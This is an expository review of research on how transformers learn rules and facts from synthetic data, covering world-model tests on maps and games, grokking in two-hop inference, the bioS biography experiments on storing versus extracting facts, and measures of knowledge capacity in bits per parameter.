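A low rate of illegal moves is weaker evidence than it looks. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, demonstrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, and the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. Suppose a model ignores the game entirely and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the columns hold 1,000 discs each, a column can have 1,001 different heights, and only one of them makes a move there illegal. The share of positions in which all seven columns are open is

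$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

The model contains no information about the board, yet its next move is certain to be legal in more than 99 percent of positions. Two very different boards can allow the same next moves and differ only in what is legal many moves later, so a test of single moves cannot detect whether a model confuses them.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. Their compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. They sample up to 30 continuations from the model after one sequence and check whether it gives every token in them a probability above 1 percent after the other. Their distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states, and continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after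 that sequence and rejects after the other. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board has a recall of zero.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "N" or "SW". Three procedures generated routes on this same map. The first found the shortest route, the second did so after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third wandered at random. For each kind of data, they analysed whichever of two model sizes predicted held-out routes better.

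| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 89.3 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Legal next turns | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
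| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The shortest-route model found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination. But when the researchers replaced one in ten of its turns with another legal turn, it almost never completed a valid route.

They also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes, adding a false street only when no real one would fit. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that none of the models had recovered the map.

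Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same models' activations and overturned this conclusion for random walks. They found that the random-walk model has an accurate map and uses it. They averaged the activations recorded at each intersection, then located new rides by finding the closest average. In this model, the method was right at least 90 percent of the time for 99.6 percent of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model usually made the turn that was right from there.

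The model's mistakes come from losing track of the current intersection. The routes used to reconstruct the maps had a median distance of 32 moves from start to destination, compared with 9 in training. On long rides, the signal for the current intersection can weaken, and because thousands of intersections share a small part of the activations, the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

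Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and could identify the correct shared intersection from the activations every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures arose later, during long continuations, so the test measured something different from what its name suggests. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

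The criticism of the shortest-route model still holds. By the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of its intersections. This figure may understate what the activations contain, since a separately trained linear probe identified the position correctly 92.3 percent of the time. But when they used the probe's directions to change the encoded position, the model made the matching turn in only 20.5 percent of cases. So the activations contain information about position, but the model makes little use of it. The model also encodes the direction of the destination, which may be enough for most turns on a shortest route.

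The difference in data size matters less here than in Othello. The model trained on routes with traffic had as many parameters as the random-walk model and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes compared with 4.7 billion in one pass. Its map was still nearly as poor as the shortest-route model's, with 17.1 percent of intersections identifiable. The random walks included more distinct routes, but they also covered situations that efficient routes avoid, which is probably the main reason the model trained on them learned a much better map.

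Vafa and colleagues found a similar split when they retested both versions of Othello-GPT. The random version scored 0.98 on compression, and the tournament version scored zero. When one move in ten was replaced with a random legal move, the random version completed 97 percent of games legally, and the tournament version completed 5 percent. The size confound remains, but it would have been hard to predict such a large difference from the legal-move rates alone.

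### What counts as learning the rules

The shortest-route model predicts almost perfectly on ordinary routes but fails when a few detours are added, which makes it hard to claim that it has learned the rules of its world. The random-walk model has learned the map but cannot always track its position. "Learned the rules" can therefore mean that a model represents the world, that it tracks the current state, or that it continues correctly from every legal state. The last meaning is the strictest, and tests on ordinary data are poor evidence for it.

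Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, applied this strict standard to chess. They trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, on random, expert-level or ordinary human games. The models trained on the largest datasets predicted legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. An opponent then played each model, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. All the models could be forced into illegal moves. With ordinary next-token training, the opponent succeeded in 97.2 percent of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, but in fewer than 40 percent against the one trained on 16 million human games.

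The human-game model looked safer partly because its own moves kept the game in positions like those it was trained on. When games began with 60 random legal moves, the opponent's success rate rose to 86.4 percent. That was still lower than the rate against the random-game model, so the chess results do not support a general rule that random data is better. More data of either kind made the models more reliable. Many of them became erratic beyond 150 moves, the maximum length in training, even though the rules for moving the pieces don't change there.

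Random data can also miss a rule that matters. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), which concerns game rules that language models write as code, describes a rule for games that reach a length limit. The rule decides about 2.5 percent of random games but half of the games between competent players. If the rule never applies in a sample of random games, no learner can tell from that sample whether it exists. The data need to cover the situations that distinguish one set of rules from another, and random play covers them well on a street map but not in every game.

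Another way to test whether a model has learned a rule is to see whether the rule helps it learn something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planets moving under Newton's laws, and it predicted orbits accurately even in new solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. The law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsensical and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. The model had evidently learned to predict orbits without learning a general law of force.

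The same study tested Othello models by fine-tuning them on small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The models tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal next moves. Beckmann and colleagues' results make it less certain that this pattern means the models had learned the list of legal moves instead of the board. In the random-walk model, intersections with the same legal turns also have similar activations, but the individual intersections remain distinguishable. Because of this similarity, when the model mistakes one intersection for another, its next turn is often still legal.

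### Two-step inference over invented facts

In games and maps, the rules determine which moves are possible. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied a rule of inference instead. If the corpus contains the stated facts that Ilse's teacher is Odo and that Odo was born in Quenby, the inferred fact is that Ilse's teacher was born in Quenby. The model receives one token each for Ilse, "teacher" and "birthplace", and has to answer "Quenby" without writing down the intermediate step.

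The main experiments used a world of 2,000 invented entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 stated facts. The model had 8 layers and a width of 768 (roughly 57 million parameters). The training data included every stated fact, plus some of the inferences that combine facts from a 95 percent subset. The other 5 percent appeared only on their own. This allowed two tests, one on new combinations of facts that the model had seen in other inferences, and one on combinations of facts that it had never seen in any inference.

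After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99 percent of its training examples correctly but had scored at most 9.2 percent on new combinations of familiar facts. Training for roughly 50 times as long brought that score close to 100 percent. Generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking.

The speed depended on the ratio of inferred to stated facts in training:

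$$\phi = \frac{\text{number of inferred facts in training}}{\text{number of stated facts that they draw on}}$$

The result above is for a ratio of 7.2. At 18, the model reached 96.7 percent on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Wang and colleagues also enlarged the corpus by adding entities while holding the ratio at 9, and the pattern stayed the same. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters here, rather than its size. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) gives approximate thresholds for GPT-2-type models, about 3.6 for slow generalisation and up to 18 for fast, and notes that they depend on the architecture.

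Changing the ratio also changed the share of possible inferences covered. Each stated fact in the larger group leads to an entity with, on average, 19 other facts from that group, so there are about 19 possible inferences per stated fact. A ratio of 7.2 covers about 38 percent of them, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95 percent. Adding entities changes neither the ratio nor the coverage. The experiments show that size alone has little effect, but they do not show whether the ratio or the coverage is responsible. A world with more facts per entity could separate their effects.

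Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to a difference in how much two solutions must store. At a ratio of 7.2, memorising everything means storing 8.2 facts for each stated one. Applying the rule means storing each stated fact at most twice, once in the lower layers for the first step and once in the upper layers for the second. Training penalises large parameters, which gradually favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty did speed up the change. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) complicates this account by finding that a model can generalise late without using such a two-step mechanism, and can acquire the mechanism without a delay.

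Accuracy stayed at zero on combinations of facts that had appeared only on their own, even after 2 million training steps. The proposed mechanism explains this, because training gives the model no reason to store a copy of those facts in the upper layers. A comparison task, such as saying which of two entities is older, supports the explanation. The model could look up both ages at the same time in the same layers, and it succeeded even with facts it had never seen in a comparison. Sharing parameters between layers helped with two-step inference. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) takes this approach with models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and describes such tasks as difficult for standard transformers.

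*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) identified more precisely which step fails. In the failed test by Wang and colleagues, both facts had appeared in training only on their own. Ye and colleagues combined one such fact with one that had also been used in training inferences. With enough training, their model could use the isolated fact for the first step, but never for the second. They then chose facts that did appear in training inferences and removed every inference that used one of them as the second step. The model failed on exactly the questions that needed those facts in that position, although it had seen them on their own and as first steps.

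## Synthetic biographies and the difference between storing and using a fact

In the two-step experiments, models had learned every stated fact but could not use some of them as the second step of an inference. Models trained on invented biographies can fail at the simpler task of answering a direct question about a person, even when they complete each sentence of that person's biography correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li built a corpus called bioS to study when this happens.

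### The bioS corpus

The basic corpus covers 100,000 people, each with a unique full name. The generator draws birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently, so a birth city offers no clue to the university. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the location of the employer's headquarters. The generator writes one sentence per attribute, choosing each from about 50 templates. A biography in this style, with made-up places and institutions, might read:

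> Ilse Wren Marrow celebrates her birthday on March 14, 1962. She spent her childhood in Quenby. She attended lectures at Harrow Vale University. She specialised in Geology. She built her career at Tolliver Freight. She reported for work in Port Ansel.

In the simplest version of the corpus, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in this order, and the name appears only in the first sentence. Other versions give each person several biographies, with new templates, a new order or the full name in every sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li also made a less regular corpus, bioR, by having the language model Llama write short biographies of the same people.

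### Storage, extraction and the split of people

A model has stored a fact if it can complete the training sentence. For example, given Ilse's biography up to "She spent her childhood in", it continues with "Quenby". It can extract the fact if it can answer "What is the birth city of Ilse Wren Marrow?" when the training data contained no questions about Ilse.

Biographies contain no questions, so a model trained only on them needs some fine-tuning to learn the question format. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model on the biographies of all 100,000 people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. Apart from lucky guesses, a correct answer about someone in the second half has to come from that person's biography. When the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters, the model only memorised the answers it was given. Its answers were nearly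 perfect for the first half and almost always wrong for the second.

### What varied text changes

After pretraining on one fixed biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99 percent accuracy, so it had stored the facts almost perfectly. Yet after fine-tuning, it answered only 9.7 percent of the test questions correctly. A model pretrained on five reworded and reordered biographies of each person answered 96.6 percent correctly.

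In both cases the model had about 540 exposures to each person, either to one text or spread over five, so slow learning cannot explain the difference. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed after 1,350 passes through the data with one biography per person.

The 9.7 percent average over six attributes makes the model look better than it was. Always guessing the most common value for each attribute would average about 2.7 percent, mainly because 13.7 percent of the employers have their headquarters in New York. The model scored 13.8 percent on the city of work, about the same as always guessing New York, and 1.1 percent on employers. It scored highest, 33 percent, on the birth date, the only attribute that always came right after the name.

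Other versions of the corpus separate the effects of wording and order:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| One set of sentences, shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Reordering helped more than rewording, provided the model saw the same person's facts in several orders. A single random order was slightly worse than the standard one, presumably because the birth date no longer had its fixed place next to the name. The result is not specific to one set of templates. Zucchet and colleagues found much the same with their own version of the corpus, which uses different templates and has no link between employer and city. In their tests, random order was crucial, and some variety of wording was also necessary.

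### Where the model ties a fact to a name

Allen-Zhu and Li trace the failure to the cues the model can use to predict each attribute. With one fixed text, the model doesn't have to connect Ilse's employer with her name, because the text gives her birth date, birth city, university and major first. Birth date and birth city alone allow more than 13 million combinations, enough to single out almost anyone among 100,000 people. A question supplies the name but none of these other cues. In shuffled biographies, any attribute may come first, so the name is the only cue that is always available.

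They tested this explanation with probes, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Their probes were linear, applied to the final activations, and combined with a small adjustment to the model's input layer. The probes predicted the attributes from six points in the biography, each just before one of the attributes. In the model trained on single biographies, accuracy for the employer was about 2 percent until the text reached the employer sentence, where it jumped to nearly 100 percent. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, accuracy was already close to 100 percent at the first point, after the name but before any of the attributes.

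Another version of the corpus kept the attributes in fixed pairs, such as university followed by major, and shuffled only the order of the pairs. The probe then predicted the major much better once the university had appeared. The explanation implies this result, because the earlier attribute in each pair was still a reliable cue to the later one.

In a second kind of probing, the model was given only the name. Across the corpora, this probe's accuracy closely matched the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's answers. That agreement is partly to be expected, because training a probe to predict attributes from a name is nearly the same as lightly fine-tuning the model on questions. The evidence about position is more informative, since it shows which parts of the text the model relied on.

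Research on models trained on ordinary text also offers some support. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) studied eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a known relation, such as city to continent, and replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the new pairs, such as Paris and "crab", and asked for Munich's animal. Across 70 relations, success correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation from the pretrained model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, how often the subjects occur in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. The study did not vary the pretraining text, so it supports the link between linear readability and use, but not the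 claim that varied text produces that readability.

### Questions and other people's biographies in pretraining

Fine-tuning on questions after pretraining may come too late. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models from scratch on all the biographies together with questions about half the people. Even with one fixed biography per person, such a model answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half correctly. The learning curves show that the model first learned the facts about the first half from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Questions made up 80 percent of the training tokens, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and a lower share worked less well. Mixing also helps when training starts from a pretrained model. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compared mixed fine-tuning with fine-tuning on biographies first and questions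 second. Both models stored the biographies, but the mixed one did much better on held-out questions.

Varied text about some people can also make facts about others extractable. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original group kept one biography per person, in a random order. After fine-tuning on questions about celebrities only, the model's accuracy on the original group was 86.8 percent, compared with 4.4 percent without the celebrities, although the text about the original group was the same. In the Llama-written corpus, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent.

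The celebrity biographies seem to teach the model to tie facts to names in general, and the probes showed that it did this for the original group too. But the benefit shrank when the two groups' biographies differed in format. When text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrity biographies, the model's English improved but it still extracted facts poorly. What the model learns about tying facts to names apparently carries over only between texts of similar form.

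### What a model can do with a fact it can extract

Being able to extract a fact does not mean being able to reason with it. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li started from the model trained on five shuffled biographies, which can give nearly everyone's birth month and major. They assigned each of the 100 majors an arbitrary score from 0 to 99, then fine-tuned the model on simple tasks and tested it on people from outside the fine-tuning set. In one condition the model answered directly, and in the other it first wrote down the relevant facts, such as "October; September". With 50,000 people in the fine-tuning set, the results were:

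| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a birth month is even | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Say which of two birth months is later | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Say which of two majors scores higher | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Give the difference between two majors' scores | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model could learn the month tasks, but they took a surprising amount of data. It only had to sort twelve months into odd and even, yet with 10,000 people its direct answers were right just 75.9 percent of the time. Accuracy at comparing majors directly stayed close to chance, even with 2.5 million examples and a larger model. The same number of examples was enough when the model wrote the majors down first, so the scores themselves were not too hard to learn. Practice at writing the facts first did little to improve the model's direct answers.

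These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models learned to compare two entities' ages without intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues trained their models on facts and comparisons together from the start, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li introduced comparisons only in fine-tuning. The limit may therefore depend on when a model is trained on the task as well as on the task itself.

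The models had near-zero accuracy when searching in the opposite direction, from attributes to a name, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name. Neither varying the biographies nor including questions in pretraining changed this. Accuracy improved only when the corpus put some attributes before the name, in which case the task was no longer a reverse search.

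Researchers call this failure the reversal curse, and later work traces it to the order of the text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, which is evidence against the idea that models fail to grasp inverse relations. Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that reverse search is a fundamental limitation of models that predict text from left to right now looks too strong. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which do not state any reversed fact. A pretrained model with a billion parameters then succeeded on 50 percent of reversal tasks, up from nearly zero.

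Combining facts about several people is difficult too. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models pretrained on five varied biographies per person answered one-step questions almost perfectly but performed at chance level on questions with two or three steps.

Large models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-4 in 2023, it compared the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 correctly only 52.3 percent of the time. More recent models do better on the related task of combining known facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions correctly. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found that three large models answered 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions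 correctly, but at most 12 percent of questions with four or more steps, although they knew every fact involved.

### Whether templates exaggerate the effect

Rewriting a web corpus should produce a much smaller gain than the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. The low figure comes from a model that sees each person's facts hundreds of times, always in the same words, whereas well-known facts on the web already appear in many wordings and contexts.

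The failure also occurs in less templated text. In bioR, Llama wrote the biographies more freely and the order of the facts varied from person to person, but training on one biography per person still gave only 10.0 percent accuracy. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) reports the same tendency with real facts. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on films and their directors answered unseen questions more accurately when the training data included more phrasings of each fact. Those phrasings were also templates, so the experiment provides little evidence about natural prose.

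Evidence from longer natural documents weakens the case for rewording in particular. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, inserted 36 recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports into the continued training of OLMo-2 models. They found that paraphrasing helped mainly at small batch sizes, when the model processed few text sequences before each update. With small batches, the model can overfit a repeated document, which paraphrases partly prevent. The additional unrelated text in a large batch has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues use this to explain why Allen-Zhu and Li saw large gains from paraphrasing at a batch size of 96, while Chang and colleagues (2024) found that it made factual learning worse at 2,048.

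In the test closest to real pretraining, with a batch size of 1,024, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 37.2 percent of multiple-choice questions about stated facts after training on repeated originals and 37.5 percent after training on paraphrases. Adding textbook chapters, blog posts and questions with answers that explained the same material raised this to 40.3 percent, with the total amount of text on the subject held constant. Such texts change the order and context of the facts as well as the words, so their advantage fits the bioS finding that reordering matters more than rewording. Another possible reason that all these gains are small is that a model pretrained on the web has already been trained on varied text about many people and subjects, which could act like the celebrities in bioS. This is uncertain because Wikipedia text did not help in that experiment.

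The Russian company Yandex tested the idea while developing a commercial model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports short runs of continued pretraining on encyclopedia pages that contained the answers to a factual test. The model scored 59.5 percent after training on repeated copies of the original pages. Adding rewrites raised the score by 4.6 points, and adding both rewrites and questions raised it by 6.9. The expected gains did not appear in longer runs with much more text. The developers attributed this to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the training data. Rewriting about 30 percent of a broader collection of factual web pages improved the score on another test by about 3 points.

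Varying how facts are presented thus helps outside templated text, as it did in bioS, but not by the same amount. It adds a few points in a model that already knows a great deal, and it can determine whether a model succeeds when a fact would otherwise appear in only one form. The limits on combining facts may also look worse when the facts are invented. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that fine-tuned models failed to combine two synthetic facts but could combine a synthetic fact with a natural one.

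### Learning facts one at a time in Qwen3-4B

In bioS, every person stays in the training data until training ends. Adding facts to a finished model without losing earlier ones is a different problem. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they used either the same statement in two formats or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences of the fact.

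The first result closely resembles the difference between storage and extraction. After training on repeated statements of a single fact, the model often recited the fact when asked for a conclusion that followed from it. Scores were 26 to 28 points higher when grading accepted these recitations than when it was strict. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Practice at drawing conclusions was not the main reason for the smaller gap, because in a separate test, 24 varied examples that only restated the fact or asked for it reduced the gap to 5.4 points.

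After all twenty facts, strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1 percent with repeated statements and 46 percent with varied examples. A second set of facts gave 2.9 and 36.8 percent. It is tempting to read this as the bioS effect again, with varied wording making each fact more durable, but another experiment points elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two stages separately:

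| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The figures show strict accuracy on the first fact, measured at the end. This accuracy depended on how the model learned the later facts, while how it had learned the first one made no clear difference. Repeated statements therefore mainly reduce accuracy on facts learned before them.

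Part of this harm may come from the size of the updates. Repeating one sentence changed the parameters more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Most of their facts also contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, whereas the model trained on bioS started from scratch, with no earlier facts about the people in it. Even training on the varied examples reduced the average score on a set of unrelated tasks from 81.0 to 62.3 percent.

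In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact it had learned earlier, but the original statement kept a median of 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained from training. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. The remaining gain suggests that later training had blocked access to these facts without fully erasing them, although a raised probability for one sentence doesn't prove that the fact can be recovered.

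## How often a fact must be seen

No fixed number of exposures is enough in every corpus. In the bioS experiments, models had about 540 exposures to each person. In some toy corpora, models learn most facts within 100 exposures, while in another, a model had learned almost no facts after 3,000. These counts are hard to compare, partly because "repetition" can refer to four different quantities.

### Four meanings of repetition

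Suppose a model trains on a billion tokens of text that state Ilse Marrow's birthplace 100 times. If training continues for another billion tokens of the same mixture, the model will have 200 exposures to her birthplace, but the fact's share of the corpus will stay the same. If the additional billion tokens contain no biographies, the number of exposures will stay at 100 and the share will halve.

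The number of exposures to a fact differs from the number of passes over the data. A fact can get 100 exposures from one sentence in a text that training goes through 100 times, or from 100 sentences in a text that it goes through once. Exposures can also come early or late in training, and close together or far apart.

In a 2024 study of how much a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li kept exposures to each person at 1,000 and varied the number of passes through the corpus. The first corpus had a single fixed biography per person, so training took 1,000 passes. The second had 40 biographies per person, written by Llama 2, and took 25 passes. For the third, the generator wrote a new biography for every exposure, so training took less than one pass. The models stored about the same amount from each corpus, and slightly more from the third. The number of exposures therefore matters much more for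 storage than the number of passes, although varied wording strongly affects whether a model can use what it has stored.

Timing matters because the effect of an exposure fades. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang and colleagues inserted new facts into the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The probability of the correct answer rose immediately after each exposure, then fell partway back before the next one. On this account, a model learns a fact when the gains build up faster than they fade.

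### Counting knowledge in bits

To compare models and corpora of different sizes, Allen-Zhu and Li measure knowledge in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among *n* options takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. The generator for bioS draws birth dates from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits. The other attributes need fewer:

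| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The model also has to learn which names occur. The generator can produce 160 million full names, and a corpus of 100,000 people uses one in 1,600 of them, which adds about 10.6 bits per person. This brings the total to about 58.2 bits per person, or 5.8 million bits for the whole corpus.

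A trained model may know a fact only partly. If it gives Quenby a probability of 0.25 as Ilse's birthplace, it has narrowed 200 cities down to the equivalent of four, and has stored 5.64 of the 7.64 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate this for the whole corpus from the model's loss and divide by the number of parameters, *P*:

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

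Here *N* is the number of people, *N*<sub>0</sub> the number of possible names and *S*<sub>0</sub> the number of possible combinations of attributes. The model's average loss per person is *p*<sub>1</sub> for the name and *p*<sub>2</sub> for all the attribute values together, excluding the words of the templates. A model that has stored nothing about individuals has a *p*<sub>2</sub> of ln *S*<sub>0</sub>, which makes the second term zero. If the model predicts every value correctly and with certainty, *p*<sub>2</sub> is zero and the second term is 47.59 bits per person.

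Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-type models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. A large model trained on a small corpus stores few bits per parameter because there is little to store, so the peak ratio is the useful measure. After 1,000 exposures per person, the ratio peaked at a little over 2 bits per parameter, regardless of depth and width, and never exceeded 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the corpus contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. By that rule, 5.8 million bits require about 3.2 million parameters.

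After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter, so the same corpus would need a model of roughly 6 million parameters. Cutting exposures to a tenth therefore cuts capacity by about half. But every person in these corpora had 100 exposures, so the result does not show what happens to a fact with 100 exposures when other text is more frequent.

By this calculation, the 124-million-parameter model in the earlier bioS experiments that could not answer questions after training on fixed biographies was almost 40 times larger than it needed to be to store them, so it did not fail for lack of capacity.

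Architecture made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Even models without feed-forward layers, which researchers usually regard as a transformer's store of facts, came close to 2 bits per parameter. At 100 exposures, removing those layers cut capacity by more than a third, and GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as Llama-type models. Allen-Zhu now compares designs at 100 exposures because longer training evens out the differences. He also gives every person in the data the same number of exposures, because when exposures are uneven, the result can depend heavily on the format of the rare samples.

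Models can store more than 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter by training GPT-type models on random token sequences. These contain no pattern, so a model can reduce its loss only by memorising them. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83. A model trained on biographies also has to learn the templates and connect each fact with a name in any wording, but only the names and values count towards its score. This probably explains much of the difference between the 3.6-bit and 2-bit figures.

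Estimates of the model size needed to memorise a real database depend on training time. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that memorising Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters. This may be too high, because it was based on experiments with 50 to 200 passes over the data, and the same researchers saw recall still improving up to 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks is also uncertain, because it depends on a guess about how many bits of knowledge some 20 billion words contain.

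Exposures in different formats may not add up either. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters reached 83.8 percent accuracy on 15,000 invented profiles when trained on biographies alone, but 18.8 percent when the corpus also presented the same facts as questions and answers. The paper attributes the drop to competition for capacity. But if a profile contains about as much information as one in bioS, all 15,000 would need only about a million bits. That is a small fraction of what such a model can store, so slow learning may be a better explanation.

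### The plateau before facts are learned

A model's capacity determines how much it can eventually store, but not when it starts storing facts. Zucchet and colleagues tracked the loss on attribute values throughout training and found three phases. First, the model learns how common each value is, which quickly lowers the loss to the "no knowledge" baseline. The loss then stays at that level, sometimes for a long time. Finally, the model begins to learn which values belong to which person.

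The length of the plateau is nearly proportional to the number of people. Doubling the population halves the rate at which each person appears, so the plateau ends after roughly the same number of exposures per person. This may be because a single biography gives no evidence that its values will recur with the same name, so the model needs several biographies of a person to detect the connection.

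The model's attention changes during the plateau, although the loss hardly does. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. To predict Ilse's birthplace, the model must use her name. If it relies mainly on words such as "was born in", an error in predicting the birthplace changes how it processes those words, and the link between her name and her birthplace strengthens very slowly.

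Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving copies of a model at different stages of training, then training a new model from scratch while forcing it to use the attention patterns of one saved copy. The new model learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and with patterns from after the plateau, it had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, which fits the finding that the model at first pays less attention to names. So during the plateau, the model develops a way of looking up facts by name, and it learns individual facts once this works.

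A lookup mechanism that the model develops on a few frequent people should also work for everyone else. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues gave the person at rank *k* a frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−α</sup>. With an α of 0, everyone is equally frequent, and with an α of 1, the most frequent person appears ten times as often as the tenth. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. More uneven frequencies lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the few people it saw most.

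Uneven frequencies slow learning after the plateau, because the rarest people take the longest to learn. The best distribution is therefore more uneven when there are many people or training is short. Training first on a small group and then on everyone equally worked better than any fixed distribution, because it kept the plateau short and still gave the rare people enough exposures. The same effect may explain part of the benefit of celebrities in bioS.

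Early exposures thus do more to build the lookup mechanism than to store particular facts. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model does not retain data it saw before the end of the plateau, and suggest using synthetic data until then. They tested only biographies, so extending this to ordinary pretraining, where a model learns many tasks at once, is speculative.

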